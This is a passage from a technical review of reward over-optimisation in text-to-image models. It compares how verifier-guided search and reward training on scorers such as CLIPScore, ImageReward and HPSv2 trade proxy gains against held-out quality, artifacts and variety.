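Light tails are plausible too, at least for ImageReward. If its scores for Infinity's images were normally distributed for each prompt, the gain that Riise and colleagues measured up to the best of 54 would imply averages of about 1.50 for the best of 195 and 1.55 for the best of 390. The measured averages were 1.48 and 1.52, so the highest scores grow slightly more slowly than they would under a normal distribution, whereas heavy tails would make them grow faster. These measurements cover only a few hundred samples per prompt, so they don't show whether rarer errors exist. Some other scorers have a fixed maximum, such as 2.5 for CLIPScore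 and 1 for the probability of "yes". Their errors can't be unlimited, but they could still give their highest scores to the wrong images.

The assumption that error is independent of quality is much harder to defend. The aesthetic predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so its error is large whenever an attractive image shows the wrong thing. The older preference models' accuracy on position is close to chance, so for a prompt about position, their errors depend on the property that makes an image right or wrong.

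The theory of Huang and colleagues applies to images in principle, but using it requires knowing the scorer's error on the generator's own outputs. The common scorers were trained largely on finished images from other generators, so their published accuracy may not apply to a newer generator, and probably applies even less to its partial images. Blurred or half-empty images are outside the scorer's training data even before the search selects among them.

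The assumptions about beam search fit images worst. A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, but a prompt for a clock beside a bowl has many good pictures, which need not begin with the most probable tokens. He et al. also use the reward model only at the end, whereas the image searches use it at every check, so its errors determine which candidates are kept.

The distinction between bias and variance does transfer, but here variance comes only from lookahead's random continuations. ImageReward and CLIPScore return the same number each time they score the same image, so their errors on a fixed image are all bias, and repeating the call doesn't help. Averaging over several continuations would reduce the variance but would not remove any bias toward the wrong kind of picture.

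The formula d(α − βd) and its coefficients come only from best-of-N experiments on text. Even in those experiments, α and β changed with the reward model's size and training data, so finding the peak for an image scorer requires experiments on images.

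## What happens to images when search is pushed further?

The most direct evidence comes from Zhitong Gao and colleagues, who used CLIPScore as the verifier and kept increasing the number of checks. CLIPScore rose throughout, while ImageReward, which the search didn't use, rose at first and then fell. Most other tests stop much earlier, and in them search usually improves the chosen score but slightly worsens some other quality, which is a trade-off rather than over-optimisation.

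### Adding more checks

Gao and colleagues ran beam search on 300 COCO captions, keeping five partial images and trying ten next tokens for each. Each check takes 50 verifier calls, so going from 2 to 256 checks raises the total from 100 calls to 12,800. They also scored the final images with ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. The table gives the results for FlexTok with evenly spaced checks. CLIPScore is multiplied by 100, and FlexTok scores 80.4 without search.

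| Checks | CLIPScore (proxy) | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.9 | 0.35 | 4.51 |
| 4 | 85.9 | 0.46 | 4.50 |
| 8 | 87.7 | 0.49 | 4.52 |
| 16 | 90.1 | 0.55 | 4.52 |
| 32 | 93.5 | 0.56 | 4.52 |
| 64 | 98.3 | 0.60 | 4.49 |
| 128 | 104.2 | 0.58 | 4.45 |
| 256 | 111.5 | 0.43 | 4.41 |

ImageReward peaks at 64 checks, and the aesthetic score starts to fall at about the same point. By 256 checks, ImageReward has lost about two thirds of its gain. CLIPScore alone would not reveal this decline, because its gains get larger. Going from 4 to 8 checks adds 1.8 points, and going from 128 to 256 adds 7.3. In best-of-N, each doubling of N adds about as much as the previous one or less. Doubling the number of checks doubles the number of selections, while doubling N only makes a single selection somewhat stricter.

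A CLIPScore of 111.5 means a cosine similarity of 0.45 between image and caption, compared with 0.32 without search. Gao and colleagues don't report how the real COCO photographs score with their own captions, so readers can't tell from the paper when the search passes the score of a typical genuine match.

The fall in ImageReward is probably real, but the evidence isn't overwhelming. If single-image scores have a standard deviation of about 1, an average over 300 images has a standard error of about 0.06, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.08. The fall of 0.17 is about twice that. ImageReward is also a learned scorer, and it may be unreliable on images as unusual as those a very long search selects.

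The position of the checks may matter as well as their number. Of the runs in the table, only the one with 256 checks scores the picture after the first token. Gao and colleagues' default schedule also does this, with nine checks after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 tokens. It reaches a CLIPScore of 90.0, the same as 16 evenly spaced checks, but an ImageReward of only 0.33, compared with 0.55. Selecting the earliest tokens by CLIPScore therefore seems to be harmful in itself, perhaps because the decoder supplies most of the picture at that stage. Part of the fall at 256 checks could have the same cause, but the aesthetic score had already started to fall at 64 and 128 checks, in runs that don't score the first token.

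Gao and colleagues say that schedules with more early checks generally perform better. That holds here for CLIPScore, where the nine checks beat eight evenly spaced ones by 2.4 points, but not for ImageReward, where the eight evenly spaced checks score higher, at 0.49 against 0.33. A developer who tunes a search on the score the search maximises can easily choose the worse setting.

### Two ways to reach the same score on Janus

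Janus generates its 576-token grid row by row, so the verifier usually scores a picture that is partly filler. The next table uses the same captions and beam settings.

| Search on Janus | CLIPScore (proxy) | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 checks | 87.5 | 0.24 | 4.80 |
| 9 checks | 87.6 | 0.15 | 4.80 |
| 72 checks | 88.2 | 0.17 | 4.81 |
| 576 checks | 92.2 | −0.19 | 4.61 |
| 9 checks, each candidate completed first | 92.3 | 0.38 | 4.84 |

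Checking after every token instead of 72 times lowers ImageReward by 0.36, more than four times the rough standard error above. It also lowers the aesthetic score by 0.20. These drops are the strongest sign of over-optimisation in the study, and they appear at a much lower CLIPScore than on FlexTok.

The last two rows have practically the same CLIPScore, but their ImageReward scores differ by 0.57, so the proxy score alone isn't enough to tell whether a search has gone too far. With lookahead, the verifier scores complete images, so the search can't gain from patches that only improve the score of a half-empty canvas. The search with lookahead also selects nine times, while the other selects 576 times. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. A run with 576 checks and full lookahead would, but it would take an enormous amount of compute, because even nine checks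 with full lookahead take almost four times as many evaluations as 576 checks without it.

### Does a wider beam avoid the problem?

Gao and colleagues also widened the beam on FlexTok, with nine checks throughout.

| Partial images kept | CLIPScore (proxy) | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.4 | 0.33 | 4.57 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 0.33 | 4.49 |
| 10 | 92.7 | 0.41 | 4.44 |
| 15 | 93.5 | 0.58 | 4.40 |
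| 20 | 94.6 | 0.60 | 4.39 |
| 25 | 101.7 | 0.61 | 4.39 |

ImageReward never falls here, which could suggest that a wide beam is safer than frequent checks. This is plausible because the search keeps one candidate in ten at each check however wide the beam is, so widening it doesn't make each check more selective. A wide beam also leaves more candidates after the unreliable first checks, which may be why ImageReward improves so much.

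But the widest beam, 25 partial images, only reaches a CLIPScore of 101.7. In the first table, ImageReward was still 0.58 at a CLIPScore of 104.2 and fell only after that, so this beam may not have pushed the search far enough. The last increase is also oddly large, at 7.1 points from 20 to 25 partial images, compared with 1.9 from 10 to 20. If 101.7 is a misprint for a lower score, the sweep ended even further from the range where ImageReward fell.

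The aesthetic score falls from 4.57 to 4.39 as the beam widens, about as low as with 256 checks, so the wide beam has no advantage on that measure.

### Over-optimisation or a trade-off?

A held-out score can also fall because of a trade-off between two goals, without over-optimisation. If striking images tend to follow the prompt less closely, even a perfect judge of beauty would select images that match the prompt less well. In over-optimisation, the images get worse on the quality that the score used for selection is supposed to measure, or worse overall.

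The fall in ImageReward on FlexTok fits over-optimisation better than a simple conflict between two goals. ImageReward depends partly on how well the image matches the prompt, which is what CLIPScore is supposed to measure, and it improved over most of the range before it fell. A simple conflict would more likely have lowered it from the start.

The aesthetic predictor shows a trade-off more clearly. Riise and colleagues used it to guide searches with Infinity on DrawBench, and their results can be used to compare best-of-N and beam search at equal numbers of images.

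| Images scored | Search | Aesthetic (proxy) | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 54 | best-of-N | 6.92 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 54 | beam | 6.94 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 195 | best-of-N | 7.08 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 195 | beam | 7.38 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 390 | best-of-N | 7.19 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 390 | beam | 7.75 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

With beam search, the first 54 images raise the aesthetic score by 0.88 and lower CLIPScore by 0.02. Going from 54 to 390 images raises the aesthetic score by another 0.81 and lowers CLIPScore by another 0.02. ImageReward stays level. These results show a modest trade-off, with no sign of a turning point.

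The results also don't show beam search, the stronger method, doing more damage than best-of-N. With 390 images, its gain in aesthetic score is 50% larger than best-of-N's, and both end with the same CLIPScore. Best-of-N has the lower ImageReward at all three budgets, although with 200 prompts a gap of 0.08 could be chance.

When CLIPScore guides the search on Infinity, ImageReward keeps rising, from 0.94 without search to 1.07 with 54 images and 1.16 with 390. This is compatible with the eventual fall in ImageReward on FlexTok. The largest Infinity search reaches a CLIPScore of 0.86. FlexTok reached that score with four checks, long before its ImageReward started to fall. The comparison is rough because the prompts and generators differ, but Riise and colleagues' searches probably ended too early to show a decline.

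Gao and colleagues describe similar conflicts in an appendix on what they call verifier hacking. They tracked several scores during beam search over the first 32 tokens for 15 GenEval prompts. Maximising one score usually raised most of the others. But the aesthetic score sometimes fell when CLIPScore or Grounded SAM guided the search, and GenEval accuracy sometimes fell when the aesthetic predictor guided it. They expect Grounded SAM to be harder to exploit because its score can't go above 1 once the image meets every condition. This cap doesn't prevent a loss of aesthetic quality, because Grounded SAM doesn't measure it.

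### Can selection make the images collapse?

Ma and colleagues argue that search is safer than training on the same scores, because search only selects from what the generator already produces, while training changes the generator. Earlier work found that extensive training on the aesthetic score or CLIPScore can reduce a generator's output to a single kind of high-scoring image. In their tests on FLUX, guiding search with the aesthetic predictor lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.69, and guiding it with CLIPScore lowered the aesthetic score from 5.79 to 5.68. The language model that graded the images still gave both sets higher grades than images made without search.

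The argument is convincing for the searches tested, which had enough computation for 96 complete images. Best-of-96 can make an image at most 96 times as likely as it is without search. The argument is less convincing for a search that selects hundreds of times, because such a search can reach images that the generator would almost never produce. The grades average accuracy with qualities such as originality and emotional resonance, so an image can get a better grade while matching its prompt less well.

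A set of selected images can lose variety even when each image looks fine. Ma and colleagues saw this with SiT-XL, a diffusion model that generates images of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They selected the images that a classifier assigned most confidently to the requested class. With more search, the images became easier to recognise but also more alike. This worsened FID, which compares the whole set with real photographs and therefore reflects a loss of variety. ImageReward and CLIPScore score one image at a time, so they can't detect this loss.

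The candidates within a single search can converge too. *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) examined a breadth-first search for diffusion models that repeatedly drops low-scoring candidates and copies high-scoring ones. For a prompt about a living room with a green couch, the surviving candidates differed only in fine texture, while independently generated ones differed in layout, lighting and furniture. If the surviving candidates share a wrong layout, more computation can't correct it.

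Rawal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the variety of the candidates and the quality of the final image across five search methods and three diffusion models. This doesn't prove that variety improves quality, because the methods with more varied candidates also generated more of them in the same running time, and choosing from a larger pool helps anyway.

### How much accuracy does beauty cost?

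CLIPScore is a weak measure of whether an image matches its prompt, so benchmarks are a better test of whether aesthetic guidance makes images follow their prompts less closely. On T2I-CompBench++, Riise and colleagues' best-of-195 search with the aesthetic predictor lowered Infinity's texture score from 0.61 to 0.58 and its spatial score from 0.26 to 0.23. The other four scores changed by 0.01 or less. In Ma and colleagues' test on FLUX, the texture score fell from 0.63 to 0.58, but the spatial score rose from 0.24 to 0.26. The texture loss is probably real, since it appears with both generators.

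Riise and colleagues give an example of such a loss. For the prompt "a metallic ring and a fluffy hat", the aesthetic predictor selected an attractive image with no ring. The other verifiers selected images with both objects but badly drawn hands.

On GenEval, Zhekai Chen and colleagues tested the aesthetic predictor as the reward model in TTS-VAR, their resampling method for Infinity.

| Selection | GenEval | Aesthetic |
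|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.695 | 0.581 |
| Best-of-4, by ImageReward | 0.724 | 0.582 |
| TTS-VAR with the aesthetic predictor, N = 2 | 0.697 | 0.600 |
| TTS-VAR with the aesthetic predictor, N = 4 | 0.684 | 0.611 |

The aesthetic version with N = 4 scores 0.040 below best-of-4 and 0.011 below no search. Most of the larger gap arises because using ImageReward to choose among finished images improves accuracy, and the aesthetic version gives up that improvement. The published scores fit four images for each GenEval prompt. If so, chance alone would move an overall score by up to about 0.007, and the difference between two scores by up to about 0.010. From N = 2 to N = 4, the proxy score rises and accuracy falls, as they would under over-optimisation, but two points this close together can't establish it.

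With FlexTok, overall GenEval accuracy rose slightly instead of falling, from 57% to 59%, when Gao and colleagues guided beam search with the aesthetic predictor. Accuracy on two objects rose from 56% to 68%, while accuracy on counting fell from 59% to 50%. Images that look better may also have more recognisable objects, which would help when the prompt asks only for two different things, but the predictor isn't given the number of objects requested in a counting prompt.

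### Pushing ImageReward harder

ImageReward was less prone to over-optimisation than the aesthetic predictor in these tests. On Infinity, using it to guide beam search lowered neither CLIPScore nor the aesthetic score. In a test by Chen and colleagues, raising λ, which controls how strictly TTS-VAR selects, from 5 to 10 lowered GenEval from 0.747 to 0.744, a difference well within chance variation. HPSv2 and CLIP similarity, which did not guide the search, rose very slightly in the same test.

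Riise and colleagues instead doubled the sampling temperature in an ImageReward-guided beam search, which gave the verifier more varied candidates. Scores for colour, shape, texture and counting rose by 0.01 or 0.02, while scores for spatial relations and complex prompts fell by 0.01. Riise and colleagues suggest that the extra variety included more wrong layouts, which ImageReward does not penalise. ImageReward's near-chance accuracy on position makes this plausible, but a change of 0.01 is too small to confirm it.

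The lack of a clear decline may be due more to the small size of the searches than to ImageReward itself. The largest search scored 390 images per prompt, while the CLIPScore sweep on FlexTok went up to 12,800 verifier calls, and the ImageReward score in that sweep was still rising at 3,200 calls.

### When the verifier also grades the result

Measuring a search by the score it maximised can easily overstate its benefit. Rawal and colleagues measured the effect with Wan 2.1, a 1.3-billion-parameter diffusion model. Their method generates many drafts with little compute and completes only the best one. They selected images with several verifiers in turn and graded the results with three scorers. The gains were largest when the same scorer both selected and graded the images, at 270% for ImageReward, 40% for HPSv3 and 26% for VQAScore, which is the probability a question-answering model assigns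 to the image matching the prompt.

The 270% gain in ImageReward's average score doesn't show that ImageReward is especially prone to over-optimisation, although Rawal and colleagues take it as a sign of this. The percentage depends on the zero point of the scale, which is arbitrary. The average rose from 0.33 to about 1.22, an increase of 2.7 times the starting value. Adding 5 to every score would leave the ranking of images unchanged but turn the same gain into 17%.

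Comparing gains on a single scale avoids this problem. The ImageReward score rose by about 0.89 when ImageReward was used to select the images, by 0.32 when HPSv3 was used and by 0.26 when VQAScore was used. Selecting with a different scorer therefore produced only about a third of the gain. Some gap is inevitable, because picking the highest-scoring image favours images that the scorer overrates, and it doesn't mean that the images got worse.

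They also report that the ImageReward score reached 1.22 within the first batch of candidates and stayed there for the rest of the 300 seconds, and they suggest that ImageReward had stopped distinguishing between images. However, the score did not fall, and on Infinity best-of-N was still raising it slowly at 390 images.

In one example from the same study, the prompt was "a plate without a banana but with two apples", and ImageReward selected an image with a banana in it. When ImageReward then graded the images chosen by all the verifiers, it gave this one by far the highest score. This was expected, because ImageReward had already selected the image for its high score. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but an evaluation that used the same metric to select and grade images would count this failure as a success.

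The same problem affects the DrawBench comparison between Infinity and FLUX in Riise and colleagues' paper. The row for Infinity lists an aesthetic score of 7.75, a CLIPScore of 0.86 and an ImageReward of 1.68, but each comes from a separate search guided by that score. The figures for FLUX, from Ma and colleagues, also combine separate searches in this way. The next table shows the gains over no search when all three scores come from the same images.

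| Model | Source of the scores | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity | three separate searches | +1.69 | +0.15 | +0.74 |
| Infinity | one search, ensemble | +0.86 | +0.08 | +0.56 |
| Infinity | one search, ImageReward | +0.10 | +0.02 | +0.74 |
| FLUX | three separate searches | +0.59 | +0.11 | +0.61 |
| FLUX | one search, ensemble | +0.27 | +0.06 | +0.44 |
| FLUX | one search, ImageReward | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.61 |

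Infinity keeps its lead with the ensemble, so the ranking of the two models doesn't depend on mixing searches, but the size of the improvement does. With the ensemble, Infinity's gains on the aesthetic score and CLIPScore are about half as large as in the published comparison. The gains nearly vanish with ImageReward as the verifier, which leaves these two scores as held-out measures.

### How good are the held-out measures?

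Evaluating images with a different scorer from the one that guided the search helps only if the two make different mistakes. CLIPScore and ImageReward are both poor at judging position, so a search guided by one could produce wrong layouts that the other doesn't penalise. Rawal and colleagues got steadier results with a general vision-language model as the verifier. It improved scores on all three scorers, though it didn't give the largest gain on any of them.

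GenEval avoids some of these shared errors because it relies mainly on an object detector, but its fixed judge makes its own errors, as Kamath and colleagues found in their GenEval 2 paper. Even without sampling noise, a change from 0.747 to 0.744 would mean little, because search could easily shift the judge's error rate by that much.

All the sweeps and cross-verifier tests above rely on automatic measures, although human ratings would be the best check. Park and colleagues used human judges to compare GridAR with best-of-8, but the judges assessed only how well the images matched the prompt. The search also used just eight candidates, making it far smaller than those in which ImageReward scores fell on FlexTok and Janus.

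## What happens when a generator is trained on these scorers?

Search does not change the generator's weights, so a bad choice for one prompt has no effect on the next. Training on a reward changes the weights to make high-scoring images more likely, including images that the scorer overrates. This can visibly damage the output, producing garish colours, distorted objects, or nearly identical pictures from different random draws.

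### How training differs from search

Suppose a reward model overrates glowing, oversaturated colours, and 1% of a generator's images of a bus have them. With best-of-20, there is an 18% chance that at least one candidate has these colours. The search doesn't change the generator, so the rate is still 1% when the next search begins.

Now suppose that each round of training doubles the odds of a glowing image. Each round starts from the distribution that the last one produced, so the share of glowing images rises from 1% to 56% after seven rounds and 91% after ten. The glow can also spread to subjects that no training prompt mentioned, since the same weights produce every image. A generator that learned it from buses may apply it to lighthouses.

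Training can also reach images that the original generator would almost never make. Suppose a fine pattern in the sky raises the score further but occurs in one image in a billion. A search over 390 images will almost certainly miss it. Reward-gradient training calculates how each pixel affects the score and adjusts the generator's weights accordingly, so it can move towards the pattern without ever sampling it. Policy-gradient training learns only from the scores of sampled images, but it can still approach the pattern gradually if weaker versions also raise the score slightly. Autoregressive generators usually need policy gradients because sampling discrete tokens blocks the ordinary gradient.

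A common policy-gradient method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from work on language models. It generates a group of images for one prompt and gives image i, with reward r_i, the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes images with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Many versions also subtract a penalty, β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original generator. Maximising the average reward minus this penalty gives the tilted distribution that resampling is meant to produce, with λ = 1/β. However, dividing by the standard deviation changes the effective strength.

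### Training Janus-Pro

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps. Both are autoregressive, so this is the training study closest to the searches described so far. They used four rewards: HPSv2, the object detector Grounding DINO, the outcome model that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned, and HPSv2 combined with Grounding DINO.

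Each reward mainly improved the scores most closely related to it. Training the 1-billion-parameter model on HPSv2 raised its HPSv2 and aesthetic scores but lowered its scores from Grounding DINO and the outcome model. Shortly after 1,200 steps, the scores in this run collapsed completely. Training on Grounding DINO or the outcome model had the opposite effect, lowering HPSv2, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a measure of technical quality that detects distortion and damaged texture. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward (a reward model built on a vision-language model) did not rise consistently under any reward.

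Training on HPSv2 produced images with vivid backgrounds and unnatural, oversaturated colours. Training on Grounding DINO or the outcome model produced plain scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. Combining HPSv2 with Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours remained oversaturated. Structural errors appeared under all four rewards, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

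To find out why no reward prevented these errors, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with artifacts. They measured how often each scorer scored the clean image higher, counting a tie as half. Guessing would score 0.50. HPSv2 scored 0.53, DeQA 0.51 and the aesthetic predictor 0.42. ImageReward was the best existing scorer, at 0.68. Grounding DINO scored 0.58 and the outcome model 0.56, mostly because they gave both images the same score in about 70% of pairs.

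### ArtifactReward

The team's remedy is ArtifactReward, an additional reward based on prompting a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a question about whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The team left the model's weights unchanged and used an automatic procedure to improve the question, repeatedly examining the model's mistakes, rewriting the question and keeping the versions that worked best. The final question focuses on lighting, object placement and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic effects.

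ArtifactReward scored 0.80 on the 202 pairs. That score may be somewhat inflated, because the procedure needed about 200 labelled samples and it is unclear from the description whether they overlap with the test pairs.

WISE is a better test. In this benchmark, GPT-4o grades images for prompts that require some world knowledge. For example, the image for a prompt about the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should show mooncakes. The overall score is 70% consistency with the prompt, 20% realism and 10% aesthetic quality. In the table, T2I-R1 is an existing training method that combines HPSv2, Grounding DINO, the outcome model and a question-answering model.

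| Training reward | 1B overall | 1B realism | 7B overall | 7B realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.355 | 0.469 | 0.547 |
| HPSv2 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.451 | 0.475 |
| HPSv2 + ArtifactReward | 0.380 | 0.576 | 0.488 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.329 | 0.410 | 0.469 | 0.517 |
| Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.382 | 0.555 | 0.494 | 0.630 |
| Outcome model | 0.370 | 0.475 | 0.485 | 0.580 |
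| Outcome model + ArtifactReward | 0.396 | 0.560 | 0.512 | 0.636 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | 0.379 | 0.481 | 0.516 | 0.570 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.401 | 0.577 | 0.523 | 0.647 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.392 | 0.495 | 0.516 | 0.593 |
| T2I-R1 + ArtifactReward | 0.404 | 0.558 | 0.535 | 0.645 |

ArtifactReward improves realism and the overall score in every pairing. It usually lowers the aesthetic grade, probably because it discourages exaggerated colour. For example, adding it to HPSv2 on the larger model lowers the grade from 0.65 to 0.58. On LMM4LMM, a second benchmark that uses fine-tuned models as judges, it raises the smaller model's combined score with every reward it is paired with, for example from 0.931 to 0.955 with HPSv2.

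Training without ArtifactReward gave better results than the pictures of malformed bears suggest. Every reward improved the smaller model's realism and overall score, as judged by GPT-4o, despite the artifacts. The clearest over-optimisation on WISE occurred when the larger model was trained with HPSv2 alone. Its aesthetic grade rose from 0.55 to 0.65, but its realism and overall score fell below those of the untrained model. A crude reward may improve a stronger generator less and be more likely to harm it.

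Combining rewards helped more than the abstract's "partially mitigate" implies. On the larger model, adding Grounding DINO to HPSv2 raised the overall score by 0.065, while adding ArtifactReward instead raised it by 0.037. ArtifactReward improved realism more, by 0.186 compared with 0.095 for Grounding DINO. The two additions correct different faults. The best results on both models came from adding ArtifactReward to T2I-R1's broader mixture of rewards.

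### Earlier work on diffusion models

Most research on training with these rewards concerns diffusion models. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Ziyi Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one reward model and evaluated it with others. In one test, they used the aesthetic predictor as the proxy and ImageReward as the held-out measure. They took a fall or unusually slow rise in ImageReward as a sign of over-optimisation, so the two scores did not have to diverge at a single point.

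At aesthetic scores of about 7, both an existing policy-gradient method and a reward-gradient method produced pictures with much the same style, background and sunlight. Updating the policy-gradient method more often sped up training but made over-optimisation worse. Ziyi Zhang and colleagues got better held-out scores by estimating a reward for every denoising step and periodically resetting part of the network that made the estimates. In their test, this worked better than a divergence penalty.

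### Where the proxy and held-out scores part

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to flow-matching models. These models normally use a deterministic sampler, so the team replaced it with a random one that preserves the distribution at each time step. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards: GenEval's automatic checks, the accuracy of text rendered in the image, and PickScore. They computed the held-out measures on DrawBench prompts.

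| Training reward | Divergence penalty | Score on training task | DeQA | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 | 5.39 |
| GenEval | no | 0.63 → 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 4.93 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 5.25 |
| Text accuracy | no | 0.59 → 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 5.13 |
| Text accuracy | yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 5.32 |
| PickScore | no | 21.72 → 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 6.15 |
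| PickScore | yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 5.92 |

When GenEval was the reward, its score reached 0.95 with or without the penalty, but DeQA fell by 1.30 without the penalty and by only 0.06 with it. The training prompts followed GenEval's templates, while DrawBench's prompts are much more varied, so the damage learned on one kind of prompt also appeared on others. These figures are from the end of training, so they don't show the step at which quality began to fall.

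Liu and colleagues also report that the penalty does more than stop training early, because the model still reached the same reward, only more slowly, and kept its quality. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) likewise finds, with FLUX2-klein, that a moderate penalty reduces early over-optimisation without lowering any final reward.

The improvement on GenEval went beyond learning to satisfy the detector. On T2I-CompBench++, the score for two-dimensional spatial relations also rose, from 0.29 to 0.54. In a separate test, a model trained on 60 kinds of object improved from 0.64 to 0.90 on 20 kinds it had not seen in training. A reward can therefore teach a real skill, even though it damages image quality without the penalty.

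Jing Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, trace some of the damage to a safeguard that fails. GRPO compares the probability of each sampled step under the new generator with its probability under the old one, and stops rewarding changes once this ratio leaves a narrow range around 1. In flow models, each step adds normally distributed noise, so the average logarithm of the ratio is

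$$\mathbb{E}[\log \rho_t] = -\frac{\lVert \Delta\mu_t \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}$$

where ρ_t is the ratio, Δμ_t the change in the predicted next image, σ_t the noise level and Δt the length of the step. The typical ratio is therefore below 1, and steps leading to high-scoring images seldom reach the upper limit. The proxy keeps rising while a second, "gold" score falls continuously. Correcting the ratios and balancing the gradients kept the gold score stable at a similar proxy score. The logarithm is negative on average for any two different distributions, including those of language models, so the sign alone can't explain why flow models are especially vulnerable. The large differences between noise levels, which the team also corrects, may matter more.

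Yibin Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, show more precisely when the score and image quality diverge. They trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, and around step 160 the images became severely oversaturated while HPSv2 kept rising. GenEval fell from 62.9% to 59.3%, and UniGenBench, their own benchmark of prompt following, fell from 61.3% to 58.8%. Anyone monitoring only the three scorers not used in training would have missed the problem, because all three rose slightly: ImageReward from 1.27 to 1.34, PickScore from 22.4 to 22.6 and the aesthetic score from 6.13 to 6.20.

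Training on UnifiedReward caused a slower drift towards unnaturally dark images, though the GenEval score rose to 67.3%. Adding CLIP to HPSv2 brought the score to 64.9%, above the untrained model's, but some oversaturation remained.

Yibin Wang and colleagues blame an "illusory advantage" created when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Four images with scores of 0.30, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.32 get the same advantages as images with scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2, so trivial differences have a large effect. Their method, Pref-GRPO, has a vision-language model compare every pair of images in the group and rewards each image by its share of wins. GenEval rose to 70.5% and UniGenBench to 69.5%, with no sign of the earlier colour problems.

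The explanation is incomplete because Pref-GRPO still divides by the standard deviation. In a group of eight images with a clear ranking, the top-ranked image always gets an advantage of about 1.5, even if the images are almost equally good. Using the win rate does prevent one extreme score from dominating the update, since a raw score can give an advantage of up to about 2.6.

In a controlled test, converting UnifiedReward's scores into win rates greatly reduced the darkening but raised UniGenBench only from 63.6% to 64.3%. Switching to the pairwise model accounts for the remaining five points, so most of the measured gain comes from a better judge rather than from the win rates.

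Ba and colleagues, whose Pareto method combines several rewards, also trained a diffusion model on CLIP alone using reward gradients. At step 200, CLIP was up 3.4%, and two models of human preference, HPS and HP, had barely changed. By step 300, CLIP was up 6.6%, but HPS was down 2.6% and HP was down 1.0%. Over the next hundred steps, CLIP gained less than one percentage point while HP fell to 4.4% below its starting value. A fourth reward model, ICT, rose by 6.2% overall, so whether this run counts as over-optimised depends on which held-out score one trusts.

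### Loss of variety

In the PickScore runs of Liu and colleagues, image quality did not deteriorate without the divergence penalty, but different random draws for the same prompt gave nearly identical pictures in a single style. Training with the penalty prevented this loss of variety.

This harm can occur even when the scorer is accurate. If one image scores 1.50 and another 1.49, a generator that maximises the average reward should always produce the first. With a penalty of β = 0.04 and no normalisation of the rewards, if the two images were equally likely at the start, the first ends up exp(0.01/0.04), or about 1.28, times as likely as the second, so the generator still produces both.

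*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chubin Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies a broader loss of variety, in which a generator gives images for quite different prompts the same look. Its benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different identities, artistic styles, layouts and photographic tones. A poor result therefore also means that the generator has stopped following part of the prompt, which is easier to detect than a lack of variety among images for one prompt.

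They attribute the loss to biases such as HPSv2.1's tendency to give smooth, glossy images higher scores. Adding "realistic" to the prompt given to the scorer lowers a glossy picture's score, bringing it closer to human judgement. Their method learns a correction to the scorer's internal representation of the prompt, which replaces choosing such words by hand. The generator stays fixed during this step and is then trained on the corrected score. They report greater variety and higher human preference than with existing methods.

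GRPO rewards each image separately, so it does not measure the variety of the group. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) adds a bonus based on how the images cluster by meaning, and restricts changes most strongly in the early denoising steps, which largely determine variety. Semantic diversity was 13% to 18% higher at the same quality.

### What training results predict about search

Training results are a good guide to the mistakes a scorer will make in search. The 202 pairs test a scorer on choosing between images, which is the same task a verifier performs. A search guided by HPSv2 should do little to avoid artifacts, because HPSv2 scores the clean image higher barely more often than chance. ArtifactReward could also serve as a verifier, although Hong and colleagues present it as a training reward.

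In *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) used the same scorers to select images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and to train it. In best-of-N selection, the images chosen by BLIP-2, a vision-language model without preference training, got worse as N increased from 16 to 64 to 256. ImageReward sometimes chose images in which objects were only partly visible. Generators trained on these scorers omitted objects or drew the wrong number of them.

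The optimisation method affected whether training on a scorer lowered image quality. Kim and colleagues built a better-calibrated scorer by comparing an image's score for its prompt with its scores for similar but wrong prompts, such as "three dogs" instead of "two dogs". In human evaluations, fine-tuning the generator on images that this scorer rated highly improved prompt following at roughly the same image quality. Policy-gradient training improved prompt following even more, but lowered image quality.

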